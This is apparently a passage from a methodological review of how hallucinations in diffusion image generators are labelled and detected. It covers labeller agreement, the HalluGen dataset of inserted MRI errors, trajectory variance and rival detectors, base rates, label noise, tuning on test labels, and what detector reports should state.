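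Of the studies discussed here, only Kim and colleagues report chance-corrected agreement between labellers. They asked two experts to mark the hallucinated regions in 50 images and got a kappa of 0.30, half the 0.60 they cite as the usual minimum. This was a harder task than labelling whole pictures, because two experts can agree that a picture is wrong but disagree about where. The kappa therefore doesn't measure how well people agree about six-fingered hands. Sobieski and colleagues, Tian and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues had more than one labeller but don't report chance-corrected agreement.

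Still, the published rates put some limits on agreement between research groups. Sobieski and colleagues reused the networks from the RODS study, with the same 40-step sampler. Two people are even authors of both papers. Yet the reported rates are very different:

| Generated pictures | Rate in Tian and colleagues | Rate in Sobieski and colleagues | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 0.7% | 6.9% | 0.18 |
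| Human faces | 3.7% | 8.2% | 0.60 |
| Hands | 18.8% | 29.3% | 0.72 |

The last column shows the most favourable case if both groups had labelled the same pictures and kept these rates. In that case, Sobieski and colleagues would also have marked every picture that Tian and colleagues marked.

Even then, agreement on animal faces would be poor. The samples were different, so chance explains a little of the ninefold gap, but nowhere near all of it. The same calculation for the corrected hands, with rates of 9% and 30%, gives a kappa of at most 0.37.

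### Hallucinations made on purpose

Kim and colleagues say that researchers need labels to study hallucinations, but that labels are expensive and experts disagree about them. To avoid these problems, they built HalluGen, which inserts hallucinations into reconstructed images, so the location and type of each one are known from the start.

Their main dataset concerns low-field MRI, which uses weaker magnets and produces coarser scans. They imitate a low-field scan by taking a sharp brain image, changing its brightness scale, shrinking it fourfold and blurring it. A diffusion model then reconstructs the sharp image. At each denoising step, an extra adjustment makes the image match the coarse scan more closely.

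To insert an error, HalluGen picks one to three square patches, each 16 to 24 pixels wide, and changes the nudge inside them:

- For an intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the measurement, it reverses the nudge, so the patch moves away from agreement with the coarse scan.
- For an extrinsic hallucination, which fits the measurement but is false, it keeps the original nudge and adds another that pushes the patch away from the true image.

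The extra pushes stop ten steps before the end, which lets the diffusion model smooth the edges. A final check rejects samples whose patches don't differ enough in the required way, and the system tries again. From 1,450 brain images, the system produced three sets of 1,450 reconstructions: one ordinary, one with intrinsic hallucinations and one with extrinsic hallucinations. Each hallucinated image comes with a map of the altered patches.

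The average squared errors inside the patches suggest that the two types behave as intended:

| Reconstruction | Error against the measurement | Error against the true image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 0.039 | 0.058 |
| Extrinsic hallucination | 0.003 | 0.041 |

The extrinsic hallucinations fit the measurement even better than the ordinary reconstructions do, but they are almost twice as far from the truth. The ordinary reconstructions are labelled "non-hallucinated" because nobody inserted anything into them. The label doesn't depend on checking whether the diffusion model invented anything, so some of these examples may contain natural hallucinations.

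The final check is also crude. As published, it takes the difference between a patch's average value and the correct average, then divides it by the spread of the values. The patch passes if the result reaches just 0.1. A patch could therefore pass because it is slightly too bright, and one with rearranged brain folds could fail if its average brightness is correct.

### Do they resemble natural hallucinations?

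The inserted errors look realistic. When Kim and colleagues mixed HalluGen's images with ordinary reconstructions, two experts identified them correctly only 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. The errors also change the anatomy. Inside the patches, a program that divides the brain into tissue types had an overlap score of 0.86 for ordinary reconstructions but only about 0.36 for HalluGen's.

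An image with an inserted error can look like an ordinary reconstruction even if the error does not resemble a natural hallucination. Testing for that resemblance would require comparing the shapes, sizes and locations of inserted errors with those of errors that reconstruction models make by themselves.

HalluGen's errors are likely to differ from natural ones. HalluGen avoids smooth regions, partly because the diffusion model tends to undo changes there, but a doctor would worry about a false lesion in otherwise uniform tissue. It also confines errors to one to three small squares, a limit that natural errors don't have. Its final check discards weak examples, so the dataset may contain too few faint errors.

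In the supplement to the 2026 conference version, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the data cover only healthy adult brains and may not reflect hallucinations in patients' scans. They can choose where an error goes and roughly how severe it is, but not its exact shape. They also state that the "true" reference images in the released dataset were produced by a diffusion model trained on real scans. This avoids redistributing anyone's scans, but means the reference images could contain invented anatomy too.

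How realistic the errors are also depends on the underlying model. In tests on photographs of industrial products, a diffusion model trained on one type of product produced coherent errors, while one trained on many types often produced implausible artefacts.

Kim and colleagues report that detectors trained on HalluGen's examples generalize to real restoration failures. This is the best evidence that the artificial errors resemble natural ones. It suggests that the two have something in common, though a detector can transfer fairly well even if they differ in most respects. Measuring how well it transfers also requires someone to label the real failures, which HalluGen was meant to avoid.

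Constructed labels are therefore most useful for narrow questions, such as whether a detector finds a known change in a known place. Researchers can't use them to estimate how often a model hallucinates, because two thirds of the images in this dataset contain a hallucination by design.

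## How the choice of labels changes a detector's score

Three research groups have tested trajectory variance as a hallucination detector, and their results range from excellent to little better than guessing. The groups labelled their samples differently, which could explain part of the disagreement. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because they also used different generators, samplers and settings.

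### Trajectory variance and its rivals

Trajectory variance is the variance of a diffusion model's predictions of the final image over a window of steps from *T*₁ to *T*₂:

trajectory variance = (1 / |*T*₂ − *T*₁|) × sum of (prediction at each step − average prediction)²

In the toy case with modes at 1, 2 and 3, suppose four consecutive predictions are 1.5, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.0. Their average is 1.75 and the squared differences from that average add up to 0.17, so the trajectory variance is 0.17/3, or about 0.057. If the predictions are 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.01, it is about 0.00003. For pictures, the calculation combines the squared differences over all the pixels.

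Aithal and colleagues expected hallucinated samples to have high variance because these samples pass through the region between modes, where a small move can shift the prediction from one mode to the other. But the formula measures how much the prediction changes, not whether it is wrong. If a sixth finger is already fixed in the prediction at the start of the window, the variance can be low.

The choice of window therefore matters a lot, as Aithal and colleagues acknowledge. They used the last 15 of 1,000 steps for the one-dimensional mixture, but steps 850 to 700 (counting down from 1,000) for pictures of shapes, which had mostly settled by step 700. Zeng and colleagues, who use trajectory variance to control a video editor, take the last 20 steps and treat a variance of 0.01 or more as the maximum risk. They cite Aithal and colleagues for the 20 steps, but that window comes from the one-dimensional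 mixture, and the one for shapes was much earlier.

Other detectors look for instability in different ways:

- Noise sensitivity is the total variance among the pictures that Sobieski and colleagues regenerate from slightly altered starting noise, so checking one picture means generating 32 more.
- Local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a picture can vary on the surface that the model has learned. To estimate it, Sobieski and colleagues add a little noise to the finished picture and measure the squared error of the model's noise estimate. If the surface has two dimensions in a space of 100, an ideal model can identify the 98 components of noise that point away from the surface but not the two that point along it, so the error averages 2.
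- The curvature index, from Tian and colleagues, is part of their RODS sampler. At each step, it nudges the noisy picture in the direction that most increases the length of the score, then measures how much the gradient of that length has changed. RODS treats a step as risky when the index exceeds a threshold.

Tian and colleagues report that the curvature index flagged 165 of 169 hallucinated hands, 29 of 40 hallucinated human faces and 7 of 8 hallucinated animal faces, with a separate threshold for each dataset. These figures measure only sensitivity, which would be 100% for a detector that flagged every picture. For human faces, they also report that under 20% of valid pictures were wrongly flagged. At 20%, the detector would flag 208 valid faces along with the 29 hallucinated ones, so only about one flag in eight would be correct.

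### Trajectory variance in three studies

In the 2024 tests on synthetic data, trajectory variance had 95% sensitivity and specificity on Simple Shapes. It caught 95% of the hallucinations in the one-dimensional mixture while keeping 98% of the valid samples, and on the grid of bell curves it caught 96% and kept 95%. It did less well on hands, where it caught 80% and kept 81%. Aithal and colleagues also used the detector to filter each model's output before training the next model on it, which kept the hallucination rate lower than discarding samples at random did.

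*Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) tested trajectory variance as an alternative to its own method. Discarding the 10% of samples with the highest variance removed only 17.6% of the hallucinations on its version of Simple Shapes and 9.2% on hands. Discarding 10% of samples at random would remove about 10% of the hallucinations.

For the shapes, this is a large drop from 2024. The paper's percentages correspond to 13 out of 74 hallucinations in 10,000 pictures. With so few hallucinations, a detector with 95% sensitivity and specificity would catch 95% of them while flagging fewer than 6% of the pictures. The result for hands is less surprising. If 30% of the hands are hallucinated, even a perfect detector that discards 10% of the pictures can remove only a third of the hallucinations, though that is still far more than 9%.

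Sobieski and colleagues (2026) tested all the detectors above except the curvature index. They found trajectory variance highly effective on hands, though local intrinsic dimension did better. On the other datasets, all three detectors had modest ROC AUCs:

| Dataset | Trajectory variance | Noise sensitivity | Local intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Shapes | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Human faces | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
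| Animal faces | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The 2024 test on Simple Shapes gives a sensitivity and a specificity, both 0.95, instead of an ROC AUC, but these set a lower limit on the AUC. The detector ranks a hallucinated picture and a valid one correctly whenever the first scores above the threshold and the second scores below it. For a randomly chosen pair, this happens with probability 0.95 × 0.95, so the ROC AUC was at least 0.90. Chance can't explain a fall from there to 0.58, because even if the later test used only 128 pictures, the 95% interval around 0.58 would run from roughly 0.46 to 0.70.

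### What changed between the tests

Many things changed between the three tests on shapes, including the networks, which each group trained for itself.

| | Aithal and colleagues | *Dynamic Guidance* | Sobieski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | repeated shape | repeated shape | judgement by eye |
| Share labelled hallucinated | about 5% | apparently 0.7% | 25.8% |
| Sampling steps | 250 in the appendix, 1,000 in the main text | 50 | 250 |
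| Window, out of 1,000 | 850 to 700 | best found in a search near the original | 222 to 63 |
| Result | caught 95%, kept 95% | caught 18% by discarding 10% | ROC AUC of 0.58 |

The middle column is the best evidence that labels only partly explain a detector's score. *Dynamic Guidance* used the same rule as Aithal and colleagues, with a program to find the shapes, and trajectory variance still did badly. The sampler may be one reason, because a window of 150 out of 1,000 timesteps contains only seven or eight predictions when the sampler takes 50 steps, compared with about 38 when it takes 250. Another possible reason is that the generator had ten times as many training pictures, and the few errors it still made may have been of a different kind.

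The windows in the 2026 test are also odd. Sobieski and colleagues say that they chose each window for the best performance. For Simple Shapes, the best window ran from step 222 to step 63, starting long after the original window had closed. But they also note that a picture of shapes is already fully formed by step 480, so the number of shapes should already be settled when this window begins, and the variance within it probably reflects small details. For animal faces, the best window was at the other extreme, between 95% and 90% of the way up the noise scale. The picture is almost pure noise there, so it is hard to see how the predictions could reveal a misplaced eye.

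Trajectory variance worked on generated images of hands under two sets of labels. The first marked images with the wrong number of fingers, and the second marked any structural fault that one annotator noticed. The generator also changed, from one that took 500 steps to one that took 40. A detector can therefore still work when the labels change, at least when many of the errors are as obvious as an extra finger.

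All three detectors did poorly on the shapes in 2026. They were tested with the same labels and the same generator, so either could have contributed to the drop. Nobody can say how much of it comes from the labels until someone relabels the same pictures under the 2024 rule and recalculates the ROC AUC without changing anything else.

### Small samples and base rates

The 2024 result on hands comes from only 40 hallucinated pictures, so the 95% interval around its sensitivity of 80% is about 65% to 90%. For the 88 valid hands, the interval around the specificity of 81% is about 71% to 88%. The result on Simple Shapes is much more precise. About 375 of its 7,500 pictures (5%) are hallucinations, so the interval around its sensitivity of 95% is about 92% to 97%. On Tian and colleagues' animal faces, the curvature index caught 7 of 8 hallucinations, which gives an interval of 53% to 98%.

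A detector's score can be imprecise even on a large set of pictures if few of them are hallucinated. In the 2026 test on human faces, only 8.2% of the 1,024 pictures, or about 84, were hallucinated. With so few, the 95% interval around trajectory variance's ROC AUC of 0.53 is about 0.46 to 0.60. This includes 0.5, so the detector may have been no better than guessing on these faces.

Precision on Simple Shapes was only 50% because the base rate was low, and the base rate depends on the labels. For animal faces, the base rate was 0.7% with Tian and colleagues' labels and 6.9% with Sobieski and colleagues'. A detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 95% under both sets of labels would have a precision of 12% with the first and 58% with the second. A reader who saw only the two precision figures would think they came from two detectors, one far better than the other.

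A missing base rate can also make published scores impossible to interpret. For Simple Shapes, Sobieski and colleagues report that trajectory variance had a PR AUC of 0.67 and an ROC AUC of 0.58. If 25.8% of the pictures were hallucinated, as in their main study, both numbers could be right only if the detector ranked about 58% of the hallucinations above every valid picture and the rest below every valid picture. The detector test more likely used a batch with a higher hallucination rate, but the paper doesn't give the rate for that test.

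### Wrong labels and a perfect detector

Wrong labels can give a perfect detector a low score. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 faces are hallucinated, and that the labellers mislabel 10% of the hallucinated faces and 10% of the others. The detector flags exactly the 80 hallucinated faces.

| | Labelled hallucinated | Labelled valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really hallucinated, all flagged | 72 | 8 | 80 |
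| Really valid, none flagged | 92 | 828 | 920 |
| Total | 164 | 836 | 1,000 |

The detector seems to catch only 72 of 164 hallucinations, or 44%. Most of this drop comes from the valid faces, which are so numerous that mislabelling one in ten produces more false hallucinations than there are real ones. The apparent precision is still 90%, because 72 of the 80 flagged faces have the right label.

The ROC AUC suffers too. If the mistakes are unrelated to the detector's numbers within each true group, then

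apparent ROC AUC = 0.5 + (true ROC AUC − 0.5) × (1 − *a* − *b*)

where *a* is the share of pictures labelled hallucinated that are really valid, and *b* is the share of pictures labelled valid that are really hallucinated. In the example, *a* is 56% and *b* is 1%, so the perfect detector gets an apparent ROC AUC of 0.71. If 31% of the pictures were hallucinated, as with the hands in 2024, the same 10% error rate would leave it with an apparent sensitivity of 80% and an ROC AUC of 0.88. Equally careless labelling therefore does more harm on faces than on hands, which fits the pattern in the 2026 test.

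That test can't have had exactly these errors, because mislabelling 10% of the valid faces would produce a labelled rate above 8.2%. Milder errors would fit the published rates. Suppose the true rate is 3.7%, as Tian and colleagues' labels suggest, and the annotators wrongly marked 5% of the valid faces and missed 10% of the hallucinated ones. They would have marked about 8.1% of all faces, close to the actual figure. A perfect detector would have an apparent ROC AUC of about 0.70, and one with a true value of 0.75 would get about 0.60. Label noise of this size could hide a moderately useful detector, but it probably wouldn't reduce an excellent one to 0.53.

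Real labelling mistakes aren't random, and they can also raise a detector's score. If human labellers and the detector both flag extra fingers but miss crooked joints, pictures with crooked joints are labelled valid and the detector is scored as correct for passing them, so correcting the labels would lower its score.

### Settings tuned on the test labels

A detector's score is too high if the researchers use the same labels to choose its settings and to test it. With a 40-step sampler, they can choose from 780 windows of two or more consecutive steps. Some will match the labels better than others by luck, and that luck raises the score of the window they pick.

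On 1,024 faces with 84 labelled hallucinations, a useless detector's ROC AUC would average 0.5 and typically vary by about 0.03 between settings. The best of 20 independent settings would average about 0.56. On 128 hands, it would average about 0.61, because chance affects the score more in a smaller sample. Overlapping windows give similar results, so 780 windows amount to far fewer than 780 independent attempts, but searching them can still raise the score noticeably.

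Sobieski and colleagues tuned the window for trajectory variance and the noise level for local intrinsic dimension, but they do not mention any held-out labels. After tuning, trajectory variance scored 0.53 on human faces and 0.55 on animal faces, which is no higher than a useless detector could score after such a search. This might also explain why the best window for animal faces was so unlikely.

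Local intrinsic dimension has a similar problem, because the proof that the noise-estimation error equals the dimension requires a very small amount of noise. Sobieski and colleagues list a noise level of 0.37 for Simple Shapes, on a scale from 0 to 1, although they write that the best level was very small in every case. At 0.37, the error may still be useful for detection, but the proof that it equals the dimension no longer applies.

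Tuning makes a good result less convincing and a bad one more so. *Dynamic Guidance* also searched for the best settings for trajectory variance, so a badly chosen window probably doesn't fully explain that method's poor result on shapes, unless the best window lay outside the search. The 2024 windows are harder to judge. Aithal and colleagues illustrate their choice for Simple Shapes with one hallucinated picture whose prediction kept changing between steps 850 and 700, and they don't describe a separate test set. This probably matters little with 7,500 pictures and only a few settings, but it could matter more with 128 hands.

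Researchers can easily fix this by choosing the window and the threshold on one half of the labelled pictures and calculating the score on the other half. They can then swap the halves to use all the labels.

### Labels and detectors that share an idea

A detector can also score well because it measures the same property that defines the labels. If a sample counts as a hallucination when its density is below a cut-off, a detector that estimates density will score well wherever its estimates are accurate. That score is weak evidence of whether people would object to the samples.

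Trajectory variance is closely related to the labels for bell curves, although it is not a density estimate. The model's prediction is least stable between two modes, and samples there are labelled as hallucinations. How well the two match depends on the cut-off used for the labels. Suppose a model generates 1,000 points on the grid, of which 30 lie between modes and another 170 lie more than three standard deviations out because the modes are slightly too wide. A detector that flags exactly the 30 points has a sensitivity of 100% if only points between modes count as hallucinations, but 15% if all points beyond three standard deviations do.

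The toy cases are still useful, though, because the bell curves let anyone check the mechanism Aithal and colleagues proposed, mode interpolation, using labels that contain no mistakes. Trajectory variance worked on them, and the result held up when another group repeated it. If it had failed, there would be little reason to try it on hands. On a grid of 25 bell curves, *Dynamic Guidance* found that discarding the 5% of samples with the highest variance removed between 35% and 71% of the hallucinations, depending on how long the model had trained. Discarding 5% at random would remove only about 5% of them. The lowest figure may partly reflect a model that produced too many hallucinations for a 5% cut to remove.

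Trajectory variance detects samples between modes when the modes are known. Testing whether malformed hands are also samples between modes requires labels assigned without reference to density. Human labels, though flawed, are assigned this way, so the good results on hands in 2024 and 2026 are more informative than their small sample sizes suggest.

### When the remedies are compared

Methods that prevent hallucinations depend on labels as much as detectors do, because researchers judge them by how far the hallucination rate falls. Sobieski and colleagues tested two earlier methods with their own labels and mostly found much smaller effects than the original papers:

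| Method and data | Original result | Result in the 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| RODS, hands | 19.4% → 14.3% | 29.3% → 25.8% |
| Dynamic Guidance, hands | 45% fewer hallucinations | 29.3% → 29.7% |
| Dynamic Guidance, Simple Shapes | 73% fewer | 25.8% → 27.3% |
| Dynamic Guidance, grid of bell curves | 70% to 76% fewer | 20.2% → 11.1% |

Tian and colleagues report that RODS corrected 26.3% of the hallucinated hands and introduced no new hallucinations. Running the ordinary sampler for 200 steps instead of 40 achieved part of that gain without RODS, lowering the hallucination rate to 16.9%, but it took almost three times as long as RODS. For human faces, the correction rate depends on the denominator. RODS corrected nine faces, which is 31% of the 29 hallucinations it detected but 22.5% of all 40.

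In the 2026 test, RODS reduced the rate on hands by only about an eighth. The published 95% intervals overlap heavily, at 24.1% to 35.1% for ordinary sampling and 20.8% to 31.5% for RODS, and they are probably too narrow.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that RODS has no effect. Every method started from the same noise, so the fairest test would compare the two versions of each hand. The published percentages correspond to 75 and 66 hallucination verdicts out of 256, but these totals don't show how many hands RODS corrected and how many it spoiled. If it corrected nine and spoiled none, that would be fairly good evidence that it works. If it corrected 30 and spoiled 21, the difference could easily be luck.

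The disagreement over Dynamic Guidance is larger, and labels are again only one possible explanation. The original test on hands used a different network and 25 sampling steps. The method also needs a classifier, and Sobieski and colleagues trained their own. A weaker classifier could explain the missing effect even if the labels were the same. On the grid, where labels are computed with a formula, the method still cut the hallucination rate by almost half.

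Large effects are less sensitive to how much information a second annotator adds. Intrinsic Quenching lowered the rate on hands from 29.3% to 9.0%. Even if the second annotator's verdicts added no information, the intervals would be about 22% to 38% and 5% to 15%, which don't overlap.

### What a detector report should state

A detector's score is interpretable only if readers know what it was supposed to find and how hard the test was. A report should therefore state:

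- the rule or instructions behind the labels, who applied them, and how often labellers agreed beyond chance
- the number of hallucinated and valid samples, which also gives the base rate
- the generator, the sampler and the number of steps
- every setting of the detector, including the window and threshold, and which labels the researchers used to choose them
- sensitivity and specificity at that threshold, ROC AUC and PR AUC, all with intervals that count each picture once
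- the result of a trivial alternative, such as discarding the same number of pictures at random.

Publishing the detector's number and each labeller's verdict for every picture would be even better, because others could then recalculate the score under a different definition of hallucination.

Aithal and colleagues give the labelling rule and the number of pictures in each group for their test on hands, but they don't give the window or say whether they chose the threshold on the same 128 hands.
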